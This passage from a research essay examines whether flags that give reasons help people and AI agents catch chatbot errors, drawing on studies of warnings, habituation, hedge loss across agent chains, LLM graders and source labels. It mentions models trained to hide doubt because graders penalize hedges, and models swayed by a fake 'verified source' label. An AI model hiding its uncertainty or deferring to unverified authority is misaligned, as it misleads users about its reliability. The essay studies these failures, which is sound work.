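Here x is an item of data, x̂ is the rebuilt value and w is the item's share of influence on the prediction. An item contributes a lot to the score if the system rebuilds it badly and it matters to the prediction. Since the score is the sum of these contributions, the reason can't contradict the score the way it did for the scone. The reason may still be unhelpful if the score is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right.

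Wang and colleagues tested the method with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. For each image, the experts saw the model's prediction and uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the image with the areas responsible for the uncertainty highlighted, and reported whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

When the experts saw only the uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 cases. After they also saw the reasons, their confidence tended to rise when the model was right and had a low uncertainty score, and to fall when it was wrong and had a high one. Developers would hope for this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study had five experts and no group that took a second look without the explanation. The experts may have changed their minds partly because they had more time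 to study the image.

The results were mixed for the most dangerous cases, in which the model was wrong but its uncertainty score was low. In four of these 15 responses, the experts became more confident in the wrong prediction, and each time they explained that the highlighted areas matched their own sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues count this in the method's favour, and it does suggest that the reasons made sense to experts. But agreeing with the model about what was unclear in the image did not justify more confidence in its diagnosis.

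## What carries over from labels on posts to flags on AI answers

Flags on AI answers differ from labels on posts in several ways, so the research on labels may not carry over directly. Some of these differences should make a reason more effective on a chatbot's answer than on a post, and others should make it less effective.

### Admitting a possible mistake of one's own

Unlike a platform's label, which criticises someone else's claim, a chatbot's flag on its own answer is an admission that the answer may be wrong, and people tend to believe admissions that could hurt the speaker.

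In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Toronto man had become an executioner for ISIS. Some participants then saw a tweet in which CBC retracted the story, and others saw a tweet in which a third party questioned it. Among people who saw neither, 63.3% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw the third party's tweet and 19.0% of those who saw the retraction. Trust in CBC fell only slightly, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction and by 0.06 after the third party's tweet.

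The comparison probably overstates the effect of an admission. CBC tweeted that its reporting fell short of its standards, while the third party only asked why anyone had published such an unreliable source. A third party with proof might have done as well as CBC.

Admitting a flaw can also make a speaker seem more honest without making him seem more competent. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), 337 people read an interview with an invented psychologist, who said either that he now doubted one of his old studies because of its weaknesses or that the study had none. People who read the admission rated his integrity and goodwill 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale, but their ratings of his expertise and the credibility of his future research did not differ significantly. Promising to adopt at least some reforms had a larger effect. It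 raised ratings of his integrity and goodwill by more than a point and made his future research seem more credible too.

If people judge chatbots the same way, a chatbot that flags one of its answers as unreliable could look honest without making its next answer look more reliable. That would be reasonable, because a flag on one answer isn't evidence that the others are right.

But a chatbot may apologise without giving up its claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) analysed how AI models reply when a user disagrees with them. Of the replies, 32.7% contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. Users who notice this will learn to treat a chatbot's apologies as politeness. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also raises the concern that people may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate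 or incomplete" as a sign of honesty and therefore miss the warning.

A specific reason should help with both problems. Any system can print "I may be wrong" under every answer, but "the page I used lists the hours for the 2022 election" identifies a weakness in this answer that the voter can confirm. So a reason probably adds more to a self-flag than to a platform's label, provided it is specific.

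### Readers who need an answer

Someone who sees a labeled post in a feed can scroll past it, whether or not the label gives a reason. A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close needs a time she can count on, and a flagged answer doesn't give her one, so she has more motive to read the reason for the flag.

She also has a stronger motive to use the answer anyway. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer when they had advice from an AI, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the effect may differ with a more reliable system. They also didn't measure whether people checked the advice.

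The reader's need for an answer works against a reason that only adds to her doubt. A reason that also tells her where to look, for example by naming the county's website, gives her another way to get the answer. Her need should therefore strengthen the effect of reasons that lead to a better source, and may do little for other reasons.

### Answers with no political side

Labels on posts often contradict something the reader wants to believe. The gain in trust from community notes was smallest when Trump supporters read notes on posts that favoured their own side. In two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks corrected people's beliefs but made them trust the news less, especially when the false claim had suited their own views.

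Most people have no party loyalty to a closing time or a drug dose, so they should be less resistant to a reason to doubt such an answer. It may also help that the warning comes from an AI system. Horne found that AI labels reduced people's willingness to share false posts more than labels from any other source, while labels from other users had no significant effect on it. But in that experiment the AI was labeling other people's posts rather than its own answers.

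This advantage would disappear on political questions. A user who suspects an AI company of bias could take a flag on an answer he likes as further evidence of that bias, and the reason would give him a specific claim to dispute. The self-flag experiments described earlier did not compare political answers with others, so they can't show how large this problem is.

### How quickly people stop reading warnings

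Someone who uses a chatbot all day could see dozens of flags. People respond less and less to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

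Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured the effect on behaviour over three weeks. Each weekday, 102 students had to choose, install and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose warning listed one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos.

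Students who always saw the same warning rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warning kept changing in colour, symbols or animation, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

This result matters for item reasons because the text of the warning varied in both groups. The list of permissions was specific to each app and helped students decide whether to install it, yet many evidently stopped reading it when the design stayed the same. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. If a chatbot prints each new reason in the same small grey type, users will probably stop reading the reasons too, and the flag will then tell them no more than a bare one would.

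The students may have had other reasons to ignore the warnings. Nearly two thirds of the lists contained only harmless permissions, and installing a risky app had no visible consequences. People might pay attention to a chatbot's flags for longer if it flagged few answers and was usually right to flag them. The students also became more careful again after a day or more without warnings, which is another reason to flag sparingly.

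False alarms do further damage. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely were worst at detecting failures, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose alarm missed most failures and 3.03 for those with no alarm. While the alarm was silent, they also followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

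Flagging too many reliable answers could make people ignore flags and also distrust unflagged answers. The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers responded to warnings about equally often even when false-alarm rates differed.

People may see more flags in a chatbot than in a feed, so habituation should weaken the effect of a reason more in a chatbot. A good reason could slow habituation by letting people dismiss one mistaken flag without losing confidence in the rest, but only while they still read the reasons.

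### What a check costs

A chatbot can put its sources next to the answer, which makes checking easier than it usually is for a post. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where the two documents were one click away, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. When checking is this easy, people need only a little extra motivation from a flag's reason to do it.

Yet reasons can also replace checks. Participants in that experiment opened fewer documents when they saw reasons. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found a similar drop when they asked 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, along with links and a search panel. There were four groups of 48 people, who saw one of the following:

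- no information about uncertainty
- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- the answer with its uncertain words highlighted
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty

The bar resembles a bare flag, while the diagram is closer to an explained one because it shows which steps of the argument are doubtful. People clicked on links for 55.7% of questions when they had no information about uncertainty and for 31.8% when they had the diagram. Their use of the search panel fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. The bar did not significantly reduce either behavior. One person who saw the diagram explained that the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

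The checks people skipped may have been mostly unnecessary. People with the diagram searched to check 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones, while people given no uncertainty information did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. But checking more selectively didn't improve decisions. People with the diagram agreed with 51.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 51.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and overall accuracy was similar in all four groups.

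A reason that directs people to a source should therefore have a stronger effect when the source is easy to check. Easy checking may not help if the reason looks like a complete account of the evidence, because people then feel less need to open the source.

### Whether the reason rests on outside evidence

A community note usually links to a source, so readers can check the note's reason against something its writer didn't produce. A chatbot's reason can also rest on outside evidence, such as two county pages that list different closing times, and the voter can open both pages. But the reason may instead describe the model itself, such as that it has little information about this county, and the voter can't inspect the model to check that.

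Such a statement may be informative. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites research in which models had access to information about themselves that outsiders lacked, and in which their reports were causally linked to their internal states. But that link was very weak in the tests of CLUE.

A reason based on documents should work about as well on an AI answer as on a post, except that it usually can't supply the correct answer. A reason based on the model's account of itself should work less well, at least among people who ask how they could verify it. Other readers may trust it just as much, which would be harmful if the account is wrong.

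### When a reason reduces missed errors

The effect of a reason on errors depends on how it changes people's checking of both flagged and unflagged answers. A good reason might prompt people to check a flagged answer, but it might also make the system look so careful that they stop checking unflagged ones, as in the implied truth effect.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Whenever the user checks a wrong answer, she discovers the error. With bare flags, she checks 50% of flagged answers and 30% of unflagged ones. With flags that give a reason, she checks 70% of flagged answers and 20% of unflagged ones.

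| Errors the user misses | Flags cover 12 of the 20 errors | Flags cover 4 of the 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bare: on flagged answers | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Bare: on unflagged answers | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| **Bare: total** | **11.6** | **13.2** |
| Explained: on flagged answers | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Explained: on unflagged answers | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| **Explained: total** | **10.0** | **14.0** |

If the flags cover 12 errors, giving a reason reduces missed errors from 11.6 to 10.0. If they cover only 4, giving the same reason increases missed errors from 13.2 to 14.0, because most of the errors are in answers she now checks less.

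To find the point where the effect reverses, let s be the share of errors that carry a flag. The reason raises checking of flagged answers by a and lowers checking of unflagged ones by b. As a share of all errors, the user catches s × a more among the flagged answers and (1 − s) × b fewer among the others. The reason helps when

s × a > (1 − s) × b, or equivalently s > b/(a + b)

Here a is 0.20 and b is 0.10, so the break-even share is 0.10/0.30, or one third. The formula has the same form as the break-even share for labels on false headlines. It doesn't include the number of wrong answers or the original rates of checking, so those affect the size of the reason's effect but not whether it helps or harms.

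Retraining could move a model across this threshold. The 20 versions that Feng and colleagues trained acknowledged between 26% and 90% of their failures. If users checked as they do in this example, adding reasons would increase missed errors for the versions at the bottom of that range and reduce them for those at the top.

Habituation would also shift the break-even share. Suppose people gradually stop reading the reasons, so that the rise in checking flagged answers shrinks from 20 points to 5, while checking of unflagged answers stays 10 points lower. The reason would then help only if the flags covered more than two thirds of the errors. If a reason reduces checking of both flagged and unflagged answers, it can't help at any share unless people can spot the error from the reason itself.

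### The cost of checking right answers

Some flags fall on the 80 right answers, and checking those takes effort without catching an error. Suppose the flags that cover 12 errors also cover 18 right answers. Adding a reason raises the number of checks on flagged right answers from 9.0 to 12.6. But checks on the 62 unflagged right answers fall from 18.6 to 12.4, so total unnecessary checks fall from 27.6 to 25.0, and the user catches more errors with less work.

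With 48 false flags, adding a reason raises unnecessary checks from 33.6 to 40.0 and catches 1.6 more errors, which is four extra unnecessary checks for each extra error caught. In the earlier example, missing a wrong closing time was nine times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call, so the reason would still be worth adding. It wouldn't be worth adding if a missed error were only three times as bad as an unnecessary check.

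Unnecessary checks have the same break-even share. They increase when flags cover more than a third of the right answers and decrease when flags cover less. A developer would therefore want flags to cover more than a third of the errors and less than a third of the right answers.

Users catch more errors when they can test the reason a flag gives. Suppose the flag quotes the two conflicting pages, with their dates and links. This makes checking easy, so the user now checks 90% of flagged answers, a rise of 40 points, and still checks 20% of the others. The break-even share therefore falls to one fifth. When the flags cover 12 of the errors, she misses 7.6 instead of 10.0. When they cover only 4, she misses 13.2, the same as with bare flags, so the reason no longer does harm.

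Quoting lines in a flag also reduces the effort wasted on false flags. If reading the quoted lines takes a tenth of the effort of an ordinary check, the unnecessary checks in the case with 48 false flags take as much effort as 10.7 ordinary checks, compared with 33.6 for bare flags.

These sums assume that people check a doubtful answer before they reject it. Some will reject it without checking, as many people did in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues when the AI wrongly flagged correct moves. A persuasive reason that nobody can test would probably make this more common.

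### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

Researchers have measured the share of errors flagged, or published enough data to calculate it, but only for particular models and tasks. In the authorship tests described earlier, flagging answers below 25% confidence would have caught 84% to 95% of the errors, depending on the model. On the questions with buried evidence, flagging answers with confidence below 80 out of 100 would have caught only 28% of the wrong answers that had a stated confidence, which is below the break-even share in the example.

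Training can raise this share for some kinds of failure. According to *Split Personality Training*, OpenAI's "confessions" method produced models that rarely failed to report their own misbehaviour. Factual errors may be harder to flag, because a model can't report an error it has no sign of having made.

There is some evidence on how often people check answers with bare flags. In the "I'm not sure, but" experiment, first-person flags raised reported internet searches by about 11 percentage points, less than the 20-point gap in the example.

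No one has yet measured a and b, the two numbers that determine whether a reason helps. Warren and colleagues report how much less often people opened documents across all claims combined, so it isn't clear whether people checked less when the system was unsure, when it was confident, or both. Villavicencio and colleagues split their results by whether the answer was right, not by whether the system expressed doubt about it.

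The assumption that checking catches every error is too optimistic. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues had links and a search panel but answered only 62% to 66% of the questions correctly. One reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, yet got half wrong. If checks caught only half the errors, the gains and losses in the example would be half as large, but the break-even share would still be one third. That share would be lower if a reason made checks of flagged answers more effective, for instance by showing people which sentence to check.

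To measure a and b, a company would need to randomly assign its chatbot's users to see either bare or explained flags for several weeks. It would need to record how often they opened a source for flagged and unflagged answers, and whether the difference faded as they got used to the flags.

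## What happens when another AI system reads the flag

Another model often reads a language model's output before a person does. When the voter asks a chatbot about polling hours, one model may search the web, a second may summarise the pages, and a third may write the answer she sees. A grading model may also score that answer, either to test the chatbot or to train it. Any of these models can drop a flag or respond to it differently than a person would. Later stages can't restore a dropped flag, and *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human oversight can't restore a signal the software lost earlier.

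### Three steps that are each right 90% of the time

Suppose the chatbot's answer depends on three steps: finding the right county page, reading the closing time, and checking whether this election has special hours. Each step is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and the answer is right only if all three steps are. The chance of a right answer is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

If the last model outputs only its confidence in its own step, the voter sees 90% when she should see 73%. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) deals with this by separating the errors a model makes itself from those passed to it by earlier models.

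Losing a flag does more damage than this average suggests. Suppose the first step flags 20% of its results, and the flagged results are right 60% of the time and the others 97.5%, which still averages 90%. The final answer is right 49% of the time when the first step raised a flag and 79% when it didn't. If the second model drops the flag, the voter can't tell these two kinds of answer apart.

Errors in real systems are rarely independent. If all three steps tend to fail on the same questions, overall accuracy will be higher than 73%, but the voter still needs to know which questions those are.

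### Summaries that lose the doubt

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested how well expressions of doubt survive repeated retelling by Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a 195-word news story about library renovations and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times.

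On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 pieces of information survived, and the name of the city always did. About half of the hedges had gone after a single handoff, while the facts they qualified often lasted longer. A budget that one councillor thought "likely to increase" could reach the last reader as one that will increase. That rate of loss is only a rough estimate, because the researchers tracked just two hedges, and one of them ("acknowledged concerns") barely expresses doubt.

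A second experiment gives better evidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the versions were initially up to 4.81 points apart. After 100 steps of the chain, they were at most 0.60 apart, and all were close to 4.4. The tentative versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so. The chain had removed most of the difference between doubtful and confident claims, and a flag is useful only if that difference survives.

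A caveat can be lost in a single summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse.

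The wording of a flag may affect whether another model keeps it in a summary. When models shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos, they mainly removed conversational hedges, according to *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026). If the same is true of chatbot answers, summaries may be less likely to keep "I'm not sure, but", which made people more careful in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, than a formal word such as "unconfirmed".

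Storing information in a structured format helps only if the format can record uncertainty. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviews an author, stores what it learns and answers other people's questions about it. The format didn't properly distinguish stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the system presented all of them with equal confidence.

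Developers can test for this kind of loss. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a benchmark of clinical notes that measures whether a summary for the next clinician keeps a "possible" diagnosis as possible. It measures this separately from whether the summary mentions the diagnosis, which matters because a summary that drops the word "possible" may do more harm than one that drops the diagnosis.

### Graders that mark down hedged answers

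In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee and colleagues gave five models a factual question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and asked whether the chatbot was right. They also added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the chatbot's answers without changing the content. The table shows how often each of the five models accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

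| Grader | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The graders were given the correct answers, so hedges in the chatbot's answers should not have affected their grading. Human graders did about equally well either way, judging 87.3% of a sample correctly without hedges and 87.0% with them. GPT-4o caught a few more wrong answers when they contained a hedge, but its overall accuracy on right and wrong answers fell from about 91% without hedges to 76% with them.

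The penalty can reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger GPT model's responses to a weaker one's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses.

A company that used such a grader to train a chatbot would teach it to hide its doubts, which would work against the training methods described earlier that reward honest confidence. All five graders date from 2023 or 2024, and larger models were generally less affected, so current graders may do better. A developer can test this by grading the same answers with and without hedges. None of the hedges tested gave a reason, so it is unclear whether a good reason would reduce the penalty or add to it.

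### Whether models respond to warnings about a source

Asking a model what it finds convincing is a poor way to predict how it will treat a warning. Wan and colleagues (*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, 2024) gave models a controversial question with one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer they gave. The paragraphs that changed the models' answers correlated little with the ones the models called convincing when asked directly.

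Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the effect of warnings more precisely. They asked small models multiple-choice questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". In some versions they stated how often the source was right. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, Bayes' rule says that its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

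3r / (1 − r)

At 25% accuracy, the multiplier is 1, so the hint should have no effect. A source that is right only 5% of the time should make its suggestion less likely. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the multiplier about 360-fold. It increased about 4-fold for Qwen and 1.5-fold for Gemma, and both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was below chance.

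Verbal warnings helped more but didn't eliminate the hint's influence. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the odds of the model choosing the suggested answer still rose by a factor of about 1.55. That would raise an answer the model normally chooses 25% of the time to about 34%, while the dog's hint would raise it to at least 71%. Explicit warnings not to trust a retrieved passage also weakened a hint's effect without removing it.

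Both models did move away from an option when a professor said it was wrong. This suggests that telling a model what is wrong with a claim may work better than rating the claim's source, although Guo and colleagues didn't test giving the models a reason to doubt the source. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

Models from different companies respond differently to reliability labels. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four models a wrong hint from a source described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Gemma's rate of following the hint rose from 1.3% at 20% reliability to 58.6% at 90%, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT's rate stayed between 7% and 10% and Qwen's between 25% and 29%, whatever the label. The same confidence score could therefore have a large effect on one agent and little or none on another.

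AI models may use a source even when directly told to ignore it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a topic from two sources after being told to disregard the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the unreliable source was unknown, the unreliable source influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Training can make models use labels better. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) trained models to take account of credibility labels on retrieved documents. The smaller model's answers were on average 14.4% better with accurate labels than with labels based on a search tool's ranking. But the accurate labels partly gave the answer away, because they marked exactly the passages that supported the right answer, which no real labelling system could do reliably.

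A model that responds strongly to labels is also easy to mislead. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" led seven of eight models to change between 45% and 88% of their correct trivia answers. Anyone can type those words, so an agent should rely on a label only if it can confirm where it came from.

### What a reason adds to a score

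When a model passes on an answer without a signal of its uncertainty, a guess can look like an established fact. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They found that passing on such a signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. But they argue that a score can show that an answer is risky without showing why or what to do about it.

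Suppose the first model passes on "5 p.m., 60% confident". The second finds a notice that would be four times as likely to exist if the polls closed at 8 p.m. as if they closed at any other time. If the first model also passed on its alternatives, the second can update them:

| Closing time | Before the notice | Weight after the notice | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | 0.60 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | 32% |
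| 8 p.m. | 0.30 | 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 | 63% |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 5% |

The score alone would indicate a 40% chance that some other time was correct, but not that most of that 40% was for 8 p.m. The second model might then have too little evidence for 8 p.m. to change the answer.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the same research group, works roughly like this. The first model passes on its candidate answers, their probabilities and a compressed record of its internal state, and a trained rule revises them as evidence arrives. LProp gave more accurate answers than four other methods in all eight settings tested, and the internal record helped it recover from errors more than the probabilities alone did. This is some of the best evidence that a machine reader benefits from more than a score, but the extra information was a set of numbers that no person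 can read. LProp also requires access to the models' internal states, which companies rarely provide.

The evidence for written reasons is weaker. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents write down their confidence and a reason for it at every step, and kept both in memory. This raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 63.6% to 65.7%. If the test had 140 tasks, which would fit those percentages, the gain was three tasks.

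The reasons seemed more useful when the agent had to act on them. A second version told the agent to address its written concerns whenever its confidence was low, and the agent succeeded on 72.9% of tasks. An agent that reconsidered its actions without this guidance succeeded on 66.4%. But the guided agent also generated three alternatives and chose between them based on confidence and agreement. Sampling several lines of reasoning without any written concerns reached 69.5%, so the reasons can't account for the whole gain. The agent was also reading its own concerns, which another company's model might interpret differently.

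Groups of models can also exchange reasons. In methods such as ReConcile, several models answer a question, see each other's explanations and confidence, and answer again. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that the benefits of such debates are unstable and often come more from combining the answers than from the exchange. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds that models need training both to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that others state. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) instead uses a prompt that tells each model to pay special attention to the others' confidence scores and to examine low-confidence answers more closely.

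The main results of these studies don't show how much a written reason adds to a bare flag when the reader is a second model. Measuring that would take an experiment that gave the second model the same answer with no flag, a bare flag or an explained flag, and had it choose whether to use the answer, check it or look for another. A fourth version with an irrelevant reason would show whether the content of the reason mattered. This would be much cheaper than running the same experiment with people, and researchers could repeat it whenever a new model came out.

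### Reason codes and free text

A reason can help an agent most directly by determining its next step. A developer could define a short list of codes and attach an action to each:

| Reason code | Next step |
|---|---|
| No source found | Search more widely |
| Sources conflict | Compare them one by one |
| Information may be out of date | Look for the newest version |
| Request is unclear | Ask the user |

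A score of 60% could accompany any of these codes, and responding to the wrong one would waste effort. Asking the voter which county she lives in won't settle a conflict between two pages from the same county. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) similarly distinguishes missing documents, ambiguous questions and a model's lack of ability. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) classifies the doubts agents had during tasks. In 6,438 cases the agent had to identify a person or record, for example by looking up a reservation number, and in 2,075 it needed to know what the user wanted. The agent needed to look something up in most cases, so one that always asked the user would often ask needlessly.

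In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested whether codes help by themselves or only through the actions attached to them. They had Llama 3.3 70B forecast whether armed conflicts would escalate in 310 real cases. They scored the forecasts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of escalations the model predicted with the share of its escalation forecasts that were correct.

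| Procedure | F1 |
|---|---|
| One forecast, no reflection | 0.278 |
| General reflection | 0.296 |
| Model picks a code, but every code leads to the same action | 0.304 |
| Random code, each with its own action | 0.338 |
| Model picks a code, each with its own action | 0.379 |

Naming the type of doubt added almost nothing until each type led to a different action. Even then, random codes produced nearly half of the further gain, so part of the benefit came from trying something other than the standard action. Only 65 of the cases escalated, and the differences between neighbouring rows weren't statistically significant. A repeat with GPT-4o gave the same pattern, with a significant gain from the separate actions (p = 0.025) but no significant gain from the codes alone (p = 0.773). In both tests the model diagnosed its own doubts, so a code from another model might not work as well.

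Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, replaced a single confidence score with two scores, one for the agent's doubt about its action and one for how unclear the request was. When the second score passed a threshold, the agent automatically asked the user for clarification. On household tasks, half of which left out necessary details, its F1 for asking at the right time was 36% higher than that of an agent that kept a single score and a written explanation in memory. So a simple label for the kind of doubt can be more useful than free text, though some of the gain may come from the automatic rule.

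Free text can still include details that a code such as "sources conflict" leaves out, like which pages disagree and what times they list. It can also describe problems missing from a fixed list of codes, since no list will cover everything. The evidence on message formats in general is mixed. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites one study in which agents used compact formats with similar accuracy and up to 72.7% fewer tokens, and another in which restricting the format made reasoning worse.

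One flag can combine the code "sources conflict" with the two closing times and the pages' dates and links. The code would trigger the right action, and the agent would know from the details where to begin. Ordinary software could carry the whole flag alongside the answer, where a summarising model can't shorten it, and show it to the voter at the end if no agent has resolved the conflict.
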